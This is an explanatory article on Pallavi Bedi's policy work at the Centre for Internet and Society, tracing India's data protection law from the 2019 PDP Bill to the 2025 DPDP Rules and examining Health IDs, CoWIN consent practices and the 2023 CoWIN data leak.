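# Pallavi Bedi on AI and data governance in India

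## Pallavi Bedi, the Centre for Internet and Society and the right to privacy

Pallavi Bedi is a lawyer and policy researcher who writes about privacy in India. Her subjects are data protection law, digital health records, facial recognition and the rules for artificial intelligence. She published most of this work through the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation with offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi, and wrote much of it with colleagues.

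The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) lists Pallavi Bedi on its *CIS Team* page as a Senior Researcher working on privacy and data protection. She holds a BA LLB (Hons), the combined Indian law degree, from the National Law Institute University in Bhopal, and an LLM from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy in the United States. CIS last changed the page in June 2024. Bedi was still signing CIS submissions in March 2025, but it is unclear whether she holds the same post in late 2026.

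Indian data protection law calls the person whom personal data is about, such as a patient, the data principal. The data fiduciary is the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data, such as the patient's hospital. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, describes fiduciaries more loosely as those who collect personal information. A contractor that only stores records on the hospital's instructions is not a fiduciary, because it does not decide why or how the data is processed. Aadhaar, which often comes up in Indian debates about privacy, is the 12-digit identity number that the government issues to residents and links to their biometric data, such as fingerprints.

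### CIS and its money

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), which dates from 2008, describes its work as interdisciplinary research on the internet and digital technologies. Its topics include accessibility for people with disabilities, telecommunications, copyright, privacy and cyber-security. Much of its output is also advocacy. CIS researchers read draft laws and advise the government on what to change.

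That role has long made its funding a public matter. In 2011, after news reports suggested that donors were behind its criticism of government policies, CIS published its donors' names and the amounts they gave. Prakash (2011), in *Sources of CIS Funding*, wrote that CIS does not adopt policy positions on the basis of its funding. The Kusuma Trust gave about 91 million of the 139 million rupees on the list, which was later extended to 2013. Outsiders can use the list to check who funded CIS, but the claim that funding does not determine its positions is CIS's own.

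By the 2020s CIS had different donors. Indian organisations must report foreign funding every quarter, and CIS publishes its returns as *Details of Quarterly Receipt of Foreign Contribution*. The returns give a fairly good picture of its foreign donors in the period when Bedi wrote her later work.

| Quarter | Total from abroad (million rupees) | Donors (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | 12.1 | Wikimedia Foundation 10.4; Australian Strategic Policy Institute 1.4; International Labour Organisation 0.3 |
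| October to December 2023 | 14.0 | Mozilla Foundation 9.2; American University 3.2; East West Management Institute 1.6 |
| April to June 2024 | 18.6 | Wikimedia Foundation 10.2; New Venture Fund 8.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 11.7 | Wikimedia Foundation 10.1; an academic institution 1.3; Privacy International 0.2 |

In the first quarter of 2024 the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) also listed the Tides Foundation and the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab as donors. The returns cover only foreign money and class the grants as "educational", so they do not connect any donor with a particular paper of Bedi's. The largest donor, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, probably had little to do with her subjects. It supported a separate CIS programme, Access to Knowledge, whose staff trained and helped volunteer editors in India.

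This money stopped in 2025. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act 2010, or FCRA, governs how Indian individuals and organisations receive and use foreign funds. Organisations need a certificate under the Act and must renew it regularly. The Act also bans funding for activities that harm the "national interest", a ban that Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises as overbroad and open to misuse. In Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *India cut off from Wiki money* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2025) reported that CIS had lost its certificate and had announced on 9 April 2025 that it was halting Access to Knowledge. Bluerasberry and colleagues found no public information about why the authorities had rejected the renewal. By 26 March 2026, 21,933 organisations had lost their licences, according to official data cited in Amnesty International's *Parliament must reject proposal to extend restrictions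 on overseas funding for NGOs* (2026). Both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch campaign against the law. Bluerasberry and colleagues note that India's Ministry of Home Affairs considers it reasonable to expect compliance.

CIS has published little since. In December 2025 the newest post on its blog was from 31 May, and in July 2026 the newest items on its home page also dated from the spring of 2025. The likely reason is the loss of foreign funding, though reporting on that loss covers only the Wikimedia programme. It would also explain why the record of Bedi's work on the CIS site ends a few months before the government finished the data protection rules she had commented on.

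### Her works, and the consultations behind them

Many of the texts credited to Bedi are replies to public consultations. In a consultation, a ministry, regulator or official committee publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment by a certain date. It then decides what to change, if anything, before it issues the rules or the government takes a bill to Parliament. For example, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft amendments to its rules for online platforms on 30 March 2026 (Mondaq, 2026), and SFLC.in, a digital rights group, published its comments on 5 May.

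Groups also comment on bills that have already reached Parliament. The government introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019 (the PDP Bill) in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, on 11 December 2019. Ten weeks later, Bedi and four CIS colleagues completed their response, *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020). Its eleven numbered comments include both constitutional objections and practical advice, as is typical of such responses. The practical advice includes a proposal that the new regulator offer companies non-binding guidance on the law, as India's securities regulator already did.

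A submission is good evidence of what its authors wanted but weak evidence of their influence, even where the final law matches a request, because other groups comment on the same draft and borrow from one another. Sinha and colleagues, for example, cite comments that Dvara Research, another Indian policy organisation, made on the Bill a month earlier.

Bedi's role in the work varies. Her main text as sole author is a report on digital health policies and technologies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Her author page at the Centre for Internet and Society dates the report to July 2022 and has an entry with the same main title from December 2020. The page also lists a July 2021 piece on health identity numbers and several texts on the PDP Bill from February 2020, including an annotated copy of the Bill and a comparison with the privacy laws of the European Union and California. It shows what Bedi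 posted, and she did not write all of it alone. The general comments on the Bill, for example, have five authors.

Bedi also co-wrote a paper on facial recognition in India and several pieces on the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Blog*. In July 2023 she and Shweta Mohandas wrote an article on the breach of CoWIN, the government's Covid-19 vaccination platform. In May 2024 she, Abhineet Nayyar and Isha Suri commented on the Draft Digital Competition Bill, which a committee of the Ministry of Corporate Affairs had published. In February 2025 she, Amrita Sengupta and Yesha Tshering Paul sent proposals to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. In March 2025 she commented on the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules with Vipul Kharbanda, Mohandas, Anubha Sinha and Suri.

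She had a smaller part in two other CIS studies, which she did not write. She gave research support to the 2024 study of AI in Indian healthcare and reviewed Kharbanda's April 2025 study of the law on ad-tech, the systems that sell and target online advertising. Mohandas, Sengupta and Anubha Sinha, not Bedi, wrote CIS's comments on the government's AI governance guidelines, which it posted on the same day in March 2025 as the comments on the data protection rules.

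### The Puttaswamy test

The constitutional argument in these texts goes back to Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India. In August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court held in that case that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty (Madgula, 2026, *India's DPDP Act*). The law firm Nishith Desai Associates treats the case as the foundation of India's present data protection framework.

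The state may restrict the right to privacy if the restriction meets three conditions, which Sinha and colleagues list as the existence of a law, a legitimate state aim, and proportionality.

The first condition is that a law must give the government the power to act. Suppose a health ministry issues a circular ordering every hospital to upload its patients' records to a central register, and no Act of Parliament gives the ministry that power. The court would reject the circular without weighing its purpose, even if the register might save lives.

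A law is necessary but not enough. The lead judgment in Puttaswamy ties the legitimate aim to Article 14 of the Constitution, which guards against arbitrary state action. Sinha and colleagues conclude from older cases that a provision that gives officials discretion should also contain clear and specific guidelines for using it.

For proportionality they turn to Modern Dental College, a 2016 Supreme Court decision that sets four requirements. A measure must have a legitimate goal, be a suitable means to that goal, have no equally effective alternative that restricts the right less, and have no disproportionate effect on the person who holds the right. An imaginary rule might require everyone who collects subsidised food to give a fingerprint, to stop fraud. The goal is legitimate, and fingerprints may well catch some impostors. But if a ration card with a photograph would catch as many, the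 rule fails the third requirement, and if manual workers with worn fingertips go home without food, it may well fail the fourth.

Bedi and her co-authors applied the test to Clause 35 of the PDP Bill. An expert committee's 2018 draft had allowed processing for state security only under a law made by Parliament, whereas Clause 35 let the central government exempt any of its agencies by written order. Sinha and colleagues argued that the exemption failed the first condition because an executive order is not a law passed by Parliament. They quoted a passage from the Supreme Court's later Aadhaar judgment, according to which an executive notification cannot authorise an encroachment on a fundamental right. They did not say whether the passage comes from the majority or a dissent, and only a majority binds later courts.

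One reply is that, had Parliament enacted the Bill, Clause 35 would itself have been a law authorising each order. Whether that is enough depends on how much the enabling law must itself specify. The authors' second argument is stronger. The clause gave broad grounds for exemption but left the procedure, safeguards and oversight to rules that nobody had yet written. Without those rules, it was hard to tell whether any exemption would serve a legitimate aim or be proportionate. The authors wrote only that the clause "may be contrary" to the test.

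### Statutes, rules and policies

The underlying question in the dispute over Clause 35 is who makes a norm, and it runs through most of Bedi's work. A statute is an Act that Parliament has debated and passed. A ministry writes rules afterwards, under a power that the statute grants; they bind people but cannot go beyond the statute. A ministry or agency adopts a policy on its own authority. A policy can steer officials, and an agency can require organisations to accept it as a condition of joining a programme, but it does not meet the requirement in Puttaswamy for a law. Much of Bedi's writing on health data concerns a policy of this kind.

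Parliament must vote on amendments to the FCRA, the law on foreign funding, but the government can amend the rules under it without a prior vote. When the government wanted new powers over the assets of organisations that had lost their licences, it had to table an amendment to the Act in the Lok Sabha, and Amnesty International could call on Parliament to reject it. On 22 June 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs adopted amended rules that Human Rights Watch says give the government "sweeping new powers" to police the work and leadership of organisations with foreign money.

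The executive can also decide when a statute takes effect. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India*, a ministry notification in November 2025 brought the Act and its Rules into force in phases, starting with the provisions for setting up the new Data Protection Board. Anandan gives 13 May 2027 as the date of full effect, almost four years after Parliament passed the Act.

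In 2020 Bedi and her colleagues had complained about this kind of gap. Sinha and colleagues counted 25 provisions of the PDP Bill that depended on rules from the central government and another 19 on regulations from the planned data protection authority, with no timetable for either. They cited as a precedent the Cyber Appellate Tribunal, which the government set up in 2006 to deal with cyber fraud. Its last chairperson retired in 2011, and it was practically defunct until the government merged it into another tribunal in 2017.

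## India's data protection law, from the 2019 Bill to the 2025 Rules

India took more than seven years to move from a first draft of a general data protection law to final rules. An expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, published a draft bill in July 2018. The government introduced its own version, the PDP Bill, in December 2019. A joint parliamentary committee spent two years on it and proposed a rewritten text, the Data Protection Bill 2021, in December 2021. The government withdrew the PDP Bill in August 2022 and published a much shorter draft that November. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act) in August 2023. The government published draft Rules in January 2025 and final Rules in November 2025. The ministry received 6,915 comments and suggestions between the draft and final Rules, according to *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified*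 (2025) by PIB, the government's press office.

The final rules, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), take effect in three stages. The provisions on the new regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, companies whose platforms let people give, review and withdraw consent, take effect after a year. Nearly all the provisions that matter to ordinary people, including those on notices, security, breaches and children's data, take effect after eighteen months. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*, gives the date for this last stage as 14 May 2027. Others give 13 May, because sources disagree by a day about when the Rules appeared in the official Gazette.

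### Exempting the state

In February 2020, Bedi and four colleagues raised as their main constitutional objection to the PDP Bill that Clause 35 let an executive order override the right to privacy. Under the Puttaswamy test, only a law can restrict that right. Their full submission, *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020), also reviews the Bill clause by clause and explains how much of it such an order could suspend.

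Under the 2018 draft, an intelligence agency could search people's records only if an Act of Parliament authorised it, and it had to follow the procedure in that Act and keep the search necessary and proportionate. It also had to treat the data fairly and keep it secure. Under Clause 35 of the 2019 Bill, a single order could exempt the agency from every provision of the Bill, including the penalties, the criminal offences and the regulator's oversight. The Bill also added public order and friendly relations with foreign states to state security as permitted grounds.

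Clause 35 left the safeguards to later rules, but Sinha and colleagues noticed that the clause listing the subjects on which the government could make rules did not include these safeguards. They wanted the safeguards in the Bill itself, the 2018 conditions restored, and a judge's review before any exemption took effect. Clause 35 did not even provide for the kind of review that India's telephone interception rules already require, under which a committee must meet at least every two months and can cancel improper directions. A government that thought intelligence work could not wait for a judge could still have included this kind of review.

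Bedi reviewed the parliamentary committee's report in *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right and Wrong*, an article for the Indian news site The Wire. She credited the committee with accepting that anonymised data can reveal who people are, and noted its concern about the power employers hold over employees, but complained that little followed from either point. Employers could still process some of their workers' data without consent, though now only if the worker could reasonably expect it. It remained unclear whether gig workers, who fall outside the usual definition of employment, had any protection.

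Bedi thought the committee had made the Bill's provisions on the state worse. It gave Clause 35 priority over every other law in force, and added only that the procedure must be "just, fair and reasonable". The Supreme Court uses much the same words about Article 21, but they do not specify what an agency must do. Another clause let the state process personal data without consent to provide any service or benefit, and the committee extended it to quasi-judicial bodies. A third left the government free to make policies for the digital economy, which Bedi feared would allow departments to adopt policies contrary to the data protection law.

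She concluded that the committee and the Bill recognised the need for privacy only against private actors. This is slightly too strong, since government departments without an exemption still had duties under the Bill, which also had a clause on offences by the state. But her point about the direction of change is still sound. Section 17 of the DPDP Act exempts any state body that the central government notifies, on much the same grounds as Clause 35, and does not mention procedure, safeguards or oversight. The 2020 objection therefore applies to the Act too, as does the reply that the Act is the law behind each notification. The courts have not yet settled which is right, and critics still object to state exemptions, including Chakravarty (2026) in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*.

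Bedi and her colleagues got more of what they wanted on ordinary public services. In 2020 they had objected that a department could process a person's data for a service or licence without telling her. Under the final Rules, the department must tell her, name someone who can answer questions, and use only the data it needs. The Rules do not add the separate proportionality test that Bedi and her colleagues had wanted. The Rules also cover benefits based only on government policy, without a specific statute.

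### Who appoints the regulator

The regulator has to police government departments as well as companies, so it matters who chooses its members. In the 2018 draft, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge chaired the selection committee. The PDP Bill replaced that committee with one made up entirely of officials. Sinha and colleagues recommended restoring the judge and adding one member from the private sector and one from civil society.

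The 2021 draft added the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, and an independent expert. Bedi called this a limited improvement. She was more troubled by a change to the government's power to give the regulator orders. The PDP Bill had made those orders binding on questions of policy, and the 2021 draft made them binding on everything. The government could also cut members' pay during their term, because the 2019 and 2021 texts had both dropped a protection in the 2018 draft.

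The DPDP Act restored the protection for pay but did not restore the judge's place in the selection process. Under the final Rules, three senior officials and two experts recommend a chairperson for the Board, and two officials and two experts recommend the other members. The government chooses the experts and makes the appointments. The Board also needs the government's approval to hire staff. PIB describes the Board as independent, but Siddiqui (2026) doubts this in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* The selection process seems to give the government most of the control that Bedi had warned about, but she and her co-authors did not raise the process when they commented on the draft Rules in 2025.

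### The burden on business

Anirudh Burman, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, argued that the PDP Bill over-regulated business and that the 2022 draft struck a better balance. This does not contradict Bedi's main criticism, which was about the state's freedom from the duties placed on companies, because a law could reduce those duties and still exempt the state from them.

They differ more on what companies should have to do. The 2020 submission proposed yearly external security audits, fresh consent for each new use of data, and notice to people when a company uses their data to make automated decisions about them. Each would have added to the costs that worried Burman. But it also made some allowance for small companies by proposing warnings and a gradual introduction of penalties.

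The two concerns conflict most directly in the Bill's plan for an artificial intelligence "sandbox", which would have let selected companies test products under relaxed rules. Clause 40 would have loosened consent requirements and the limits on why companies collect data and how long they keep it. Sinha and colleagues argued that sandboxes normally lift barriers to entering a market, such as capital requirements for banks, whereas this one would lift protections for the people whose data was used. The regulator would first have had to certify each company's privacy policy, which is a real safeguard, but those people would still have lost their say over the use of their data. The 2023 Act has no such sandbox.

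The Act also dropped the separate category of sensitive data, and with it the extra protection for health records.

### One test result, sent to the wrong person

By 2025, Bedi and her colleagues had moved closer to the business view, at least on when to tell people about a data breach. Suppose a clinic emails one patient's test result to another patient with a similar name. The DPDP Act treats this accidental disclosure as a breach, which raises the question of whom the clinic must tell.

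| Text | The patient | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| PDP Bill 2019 | If the regulator so decides | If harm is likely |
| CIS comments, February 2020 | Yes, with narrow exceptions such as national security | If harm is likely |
| Draft Rules, January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| CIS comments, March 2025 | If the breach is serious and high risk is likely | Yes |
| Final Rules, November 2025 | Yes | Yes |

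Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues made the 2025 proposal in their *Comments and feedback to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. They thought that almost immediate reporting could be hard in practice, and that companies would have to send notices about isolated breaches that affected nobody. The European Union's data protection regulation also uses a high-risk threshold for telling individuals. Under the proposal, the clinic would surely have to warn the patient if her HIV result had gone to her employer. If her normal cholesterol reading had gone to a stranger, the clinic could probably tell the Board without notifying her.

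The government did not accept the proposal. Under the final Rule 7, the clinic must tell the patient without delay what happened, what the consequences may be, what it has done in response and how she can protect herself. It must also send the Board a first description without delay and a detailed report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows more time. PIB puts the maximum penalty for failing to report a breach at 200 crore (2 billion) rupees. Neither these requirements nor the penalty apply until May 2027.

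The earlier CIS position seems better for medical data. In 2020 Bedi, Shweta Mohandas and their co-authors argued that a person who knows about a breach can take steps suited to her own situation, which a regulator may be unable to judge. The clinic is no better placed to judge it, since it may not know that the "stranger" is the patient's brother-in-law and has an obvious interest in thinking the mistake minor. The 2025 comments, which Bedi and Mohandas also signed, do not explain the change or specify who would assess the risk.

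The 2025 paper also identified a gap in the draft: a company had to report what it had done to limit the damage, but had no duty to limit it. The gap remains in the final rule, which requires a description of such measures, "if any". Rule 6 separately requires security safeguards, including logs that help to detect unauthorised access and prevent it from happening again. It does not explicitly require the clinic to ask the wrong recipient to delete the email.

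### What became of the other objections

Bedi and colleagues commented on nine of the draft Rules, and the government adopted little of what they proposed. The final text splits the draft rule on parental consent in two, so each later rule's number is one higher than in the draft.

Rule 10, on parental consent, requires a platform to check that a child's parent is an adult, using details it already holds or details and digital tokens from an authorised body. CIS objected that this assumes parents are comfortable online. It also noted that children can lie about their age, so a platform may end up checking everyone, which would prevent anonymous use. It proposed a separate law on children's digital rights. The final rule keeps the same basic approach. In all four of its examples, the child or parent is honest about the child's age, so the examples don't cover children who lie.

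**Audits and impact assessments (draft Rule 12, now 13).** Each year a significant data fiduciary, a body the government singles out for extra duties, must carry out an audit and an assessment of the risks its processing creates. The authors welcomed this but complained that the draft did not define how detailed either should be. They feared that without such standards, companies could use the assessment as a "whitewashing tactic". The final rule requires a report of significant findings to the Board but still sets no standards. The government also did not adopt their proposal to require these companies to obtain explicit consent and make it easier to correct data.

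The same rule bears directly on AI because it requires a significant data fiduciary to check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software" that displays or shares personal data, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. For a large social network, this could well cover the system that decides which users' posts to show. The draft already contained a duty to check algorithmic software, but Bedi and her colleagues did not comment on it, which is surprising because their complaint about audits fits it exactly. The rule does not name a test or a standard, and the required report to the Board covers only the audit and the assessment.

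**Transfers abroad (draft Rule 14, now 15).** The Act allows transfers except to countries that the government restricts. The authors read the draft as allowing transfers only to approved countries, and argued that this went beyond what the Act permits. The final rule begins by allowing transfers, which answers most of the objection. It keeps the disputed phrase "any foreign State", but uses it in setting conditions for giving data to foreign governments and bodies they control. The government can still order significant data fiduciaries to keep specified data in India, on a committee's recommendation.

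**Research (draft Rule 15, now 16).** The Act does not apply to data processing that is necessary for research and meets certain standards. Bedi and colleagues pointed out that a Google or Meta laboratory could claim this exemption and keep its results for the company. They suggested conditions such as publication or a public interest. The final standards require lawful processing, security and no more data than necessary, but they don't require publication or a public interest. A corporate laboratory could therefore still qualify, although the Act bars using the data to make decisions about particular people.

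**Government demands for data (draft Rule 22, now 23).** The central government can require a company to hand over information for purposes listed in a schedule, and can sometimes forbid it to tell anyone. The authors called this an "omnibus" power that ignored necessity and proportionality. They added that the section of the Act behind it does not mention secrecy, and asked for a supervisory mechanism to check each use. The final rule limits secrecy to cases where disclosure would probably harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security. But there is no outside check, and to tell anyone, the company needs written permission from the same official who makes the demand on the government's behalf.

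Rule 8 makes this power more significant because it requires companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for the purposes in the same schedule. In the official example, an e-book seller keeps a customer's order details even after she deletes her account.

Most of the remaining, more modest requests also failed. The authors had asked for a deadline for telling people about data collected before the Act, a reference to an international security standard, and wording against deceptive design, but the relevant final rules include none of these. They had also asked whether a consent notice must stand apart from other information. The wording has not changed, though PIB now describes the notice as "separate". The Rules explain how a bank can send a request through a consent manager's platform, but not when it may bypass the platform.

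### The law in 2026

The Rules have barely changed since. The ministry issued a corrigendum, a notice that normally corrects errors in a published text. It appears under 6 February in Simpliance's *Notification regarding corrigendum to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2026).

The Act faces challenges in the Supreme Court. On 27 October 2026 the court asked the government to respond to a petition by news publishers. According to Roy and Chatterjee's *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, the publishers argue that the Act has no exemption for journalism and so amounts to censorship in advance. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that the court also asked for a response to the publishers' request to suspend the disputed provisions and set the next hearing for 17 November.

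Other petitions concern the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records. The DPDP Act removed a public-interest test from that law's exemption for personal information. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that the court said at a hearing that it would have to balance the right to information carefully against privacy. According to PIB's summary, the government responds that another section still allows officials to release information when the public interest outweighs the harm.

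The Data Protection Board has no chairperson or members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not completed the appointments by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Chaudhary (2026) notes in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts have nonetheless been referring litigants to the Board.

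In 2020, Bedi and her colleagues feared such a delay and asked for a fixed date for setting up the regulator. The government set up the Board on paper in November 2025, but without members it cannot meet, investigate a breach or fine anyone. It also cannot approve consent managers. Companies have been able to apply to become one since mid-November 2026, as IANS reported in *Personal data protection* (2026), and Rule 4 requires them to apply to the Board.

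## Health IDs and AI in Indian healthcare

The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM) is India's national programme for digital health records. It aims to digitise the whole healthcare system by creating digital records and keeping registries of health professionals and facilities, according to the National Digital Health Mission's *Health Data Management Policy*. The government began the programme under an earlier name in August 2020, with a pilot in six union territories, and extended it to the whole country on 27 September 2021. Each participant gets a 14-digit Health ID, now called the ABHA number, which links their records from different hospitals and laboratories if they consent. The ID is officially voluntary. A person can create one with Aadhaar or another identity document, and can later ask to have it deleted.

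Bedi, in *Deployment of Digital Health Policies and Technologies* (2022), examined the programme's legal basis and how digital health worked in practice during the pandemic. She read government policies, notifications and the privacy policies of pandemic apps, and drew on interviews from Chhattisgarh, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand between August and November 2021. She reports 13 interviewees, but her list adds up to at least 16, including six ASHAs (community health workers, mostly women), a nurse, a data entry operator, two village heads and three health activists. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Bedi chose the three states because only about 30% of their people had internet access. Because the interviewees were few and all from poorly connected states, their accounts can illustrate how a system fails there but can't be used to estimate how often it fails across India.

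### What the health workers reported

In the villages, vaccination staff mostly wrote each person's name, address, age and ID number on paper, and a data entry operator later typed them into the CoWIN platform. One health centre in Jharkhand had appointed a single operator for this. Where the internet connection was too weak, operators travelled to an office to upload the data. Some people received their certificates late or with mistakes, and CoWIN still listed some vaccinated people as unvaccinated.

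A nurse in Chhattisgarh had one training session on CoWIN, had to pay for a smartphone, SIM card and internet access, and risked a pay cut if the work went badly. ASHAs officially count as volunteers and received an incentive of 2,000 rupees a month. In 2020 the central government advised the states to add 1,000 rupees for Covid-19 duty, but newspapers that Bedi cites reported that several states had not paid it. ASHAs in Madhya Pradesh went on strike in June 2021 to demand a fixed 18,000 rupees.

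In her summary, Bedi says that ASHAs got little or no training in registering people on CoWIN, but several ASHAs told her that registration was not their job. They explained the vaccine and brought people to the centre, where a nurse or someone else registered them. Activists in Jharkhand and Madhya Pradesh also told her that the main problem had been a shortage of vaccines, not digitisation. Her interviews therefore don't fully support her conclusion that a nationwide digital health system is not feasible. They better support the narrower conclusion that vaccination could go ahead where officials registered people on the spot, though somebody still had to do the digital work, often without enough staff or money.

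### A programme without a statute

No Act of Parliament established the ABDM. The government never introduced a 2018 bill, usually called DISHA, that would have created a national digital health authority. The official 2019 blueprint recommended legal backing for the body that would run the programme, but the government adopted a policy instead. In a July 2021 article for the Centre for Internet and Society, Bedi argued that the programme therefore failed the first condition of the Puttaswamy test, which requires a law.

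Her report compares the Health ID with the ration card, which lets poorer households buy subsidised food. States once issued the card under government orders. The National Food Security Act 2013 then gave cardholders stronger rights and a way to complain when officials refused them. Patients had no equivalent Act to rely on if someone misused their Health ID. The 2011 rules on sensitive personal data did not help, because they covered only private companies.

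Bedi accepts that courts can still intervene when a policy is arbitrary or violates a fundamental right. In June 2021 the Delhi High Court ordered the government to publish a privacy policy for CoWIN, almost three months after registration on the site became compulsory. A patient can therefore seek help from the courts without a statute, but she may need to bring a constitutional case to get what a complaints office should have given her.

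The complaints procedure was weak too. Under the policy, a patient complains first to the hospital's grievance officer and then to the ABDM's, with no further appeal. The National Health Authority (NHA), which the government set up to run a health insurance scheme, also runs the ABDM. Bedi objected that the NHA would be the programme's operator, regulator and judge, although the blueprint had recommended separate arms for regulation and operations.

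She contrasts this with Australia's My Health Records Act 2012. The Act provides for a system operator and lists its functions, which include providing a way for patients to control who sees their records. The operator must also set default controls for patients who choose none. Separate rules specify who is eligible for appointment to the agency that acts as operator, and the Act sets out how it fits with Australia's general privacy law. The comparison shows that India could have put such provisions in writing, but not how well they work, because Bedi compares the legal texts and not what happens to Australian patients.

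Her last objection to the policy concerns data sharing. If a patient consents, a hospital can share their identifiable records with a "health information user", meaning any entity that asks for them. Bedi thought this would include drug companies and insurers. Anonymised data can be shared for research, policymaking and any other purpose the NHA specifies, whereas DISHA would have kept even anonymised data from insurers and drug companies.

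Consent limits the sharing of identifiable records only if patients understand and control what they agree to. Bedi cites the researcher Radhika Radhakrishnan, who found that health workers supplied passwords for patients who had trouble making up their own. Loss of trust can also affect treatment. In 2015 the national AIDS agency urged states to collect the Aadhaar numbers of people with HIV, and several patients stopped taking their medicines because they feared exposure.

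### How a vaccination led to a Health ID

In January 2021 the health ministry allowed the use of Aadhaar to create Health IDs, and CoWIN began to accept it. Suppose a woman books a vaccination on CoWIN that summer and gives Aadhaar as her proof of identity. The booking pages do not ask whether she wants a Health ID. At the vaccination centre, a staff member opens a separate part of CoWIN that she cannot see, which contains a first-person declaration that she is voluntarily sharing her Aadhaar number with the NHA to create a Health ID. After her injection, she receives a certificate with her new Health ID printed on it.

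Three texts dealt with consent:

| Text | Content | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| CoWIN privacy policy, after the court order | People who use Aadhaar may also choose a Health ID; this is optional | Anyone who opened the policy |
| Declaration in CoWIN's staff module | Agreement to create a Health ID with Aadhaar and share personal details within the ABDM; right to withdraw | Vaccination staff |
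| Form for people creating their own Health ID | Agreement to share personal details and to uses the ABDM may announce later; right to withdraw | People who enrolled themselves |

On 30 November 2021, the health ministry told the upper house of Parliament that CoWIN sought and recorded due consent. It reproduced the declaration from the staff module as evidence. Bedi replied that the people being vaccinated did not see it. The ministry would have a better case if staff had read the declaration aloud and waited for an answer, but in Bedi's account of its reply, the ministry did not say they had.

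Vidhi Rawat, a Mumbai resident, told The Quint, an Indian news site, that she did not mind having a Health ID but had not known that the government was creating one for her. Bedi also cites a magazine report about a man who at first refused to give his Aadhaar details, but gave in after hours of waiting and received a Health ID. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the ABDM's own policy, which requires consent to be specific and clearly given. Bedi does not estimate how many Health IDs were created this way. An independent journal article, *Human Rights Implications of the Digital Revolution in Health Care in India* (2022), also names poor consent procedures among the problems with CoWIN and the health mission.

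Bedi feared that the Health ID would follow the same course as Aadhaar. From 2009 the government ran Aadhaar under executive notifications, and departments demanded it for food rations and other benefits. They kept demanding it even after the Supreme Court said in 2013 and 2015 that it was not mandatory. By the time the court upheld the Aadhaar Act in 2018, with some restrictions, public agencies and private companies were widely asking for the number.

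The claim that Health IDs would become mandatory in practice was still a prediction. Bedi describes people who received an ID without knowing it, but she gives no example of a hospital turning away a patient for not having one. Aadhaar also complicates her call for legislation, because people still needed the number in practice after Parliament passed a statute for it. A health data law would therefore have to authorise the programme and penalise anyone who demands a Health ID.

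Hospitals have since had financial reasons to register patients. *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024) describes an incentive scheme that pays institutions up to 40 million rupees for helping to digitise health records. One district hospital in Uttar Pradesh created more than 2,000 Health IDs in a day and registered 148,000 patients in three months. At first it had no data entry operators, so its ordinary staff did the work.

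### Comments on the policy and the CoWIN leak

Bedi and her colleagues had raised several of these problems before the vaccination drive began. In September 2020, *Comments and recommendations to the National Digital Health Mission* (Mohandas, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) asked the government to enact the PDP Bill and set up its regulator before introducing the health data policy. It also asked that hospitals and other data fiduciaries keep copies of each consent for investigators to check. Such copies might have settled the later dispute about CoWIN.

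The draft policy already said that nobody should lose access to healthcare for lack of a Health ID. The authors welcomed this but noted that a similar promise about Aadhaar had not been fully effective. They proposed independent investigations when there was evidence of exclusion, and liability for the institutions responsible. They also wanted state governments' approval, because the Constitution makes health a state responsibility. The government issued the final policy that December, without a data protection law.

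The NHA published a revised draft in April 2022. Kundu, Mohandas and Bedi wrote *Comments to the Draft National Health Data Management Policy 2.0* jointly with other groups, including the digital rights organisations Access Now and the Internet Freedom Foundation. The response raised broad concerns and did not go through the draft clause by clause. In a separate letter, *Second time's not the charm*, the Internet Freedom Foundation criticised the draft's weak legal foundation and heavy reliance on Aadhaar.

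In June 2023 a Telegram bot gave out names, Aadhaar numbers and passport numbers to anyone who entered a vaccinated person's phone number. The health ministry denied a breach. The Hindu reported that a minister in the electronics and IT ministry said CoWIN had not been "directly breached". In an article for The Quint, Mohandas and Bedi read the minister's statement as an admission of some form of breach, which is slightly more than he said. They asked CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, to publish its findings so that other institutions could look for the same weakness. The request was reasonable whichever account was right, because the public still did not know how the bot had obtained the data.

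### Health data loses its special status

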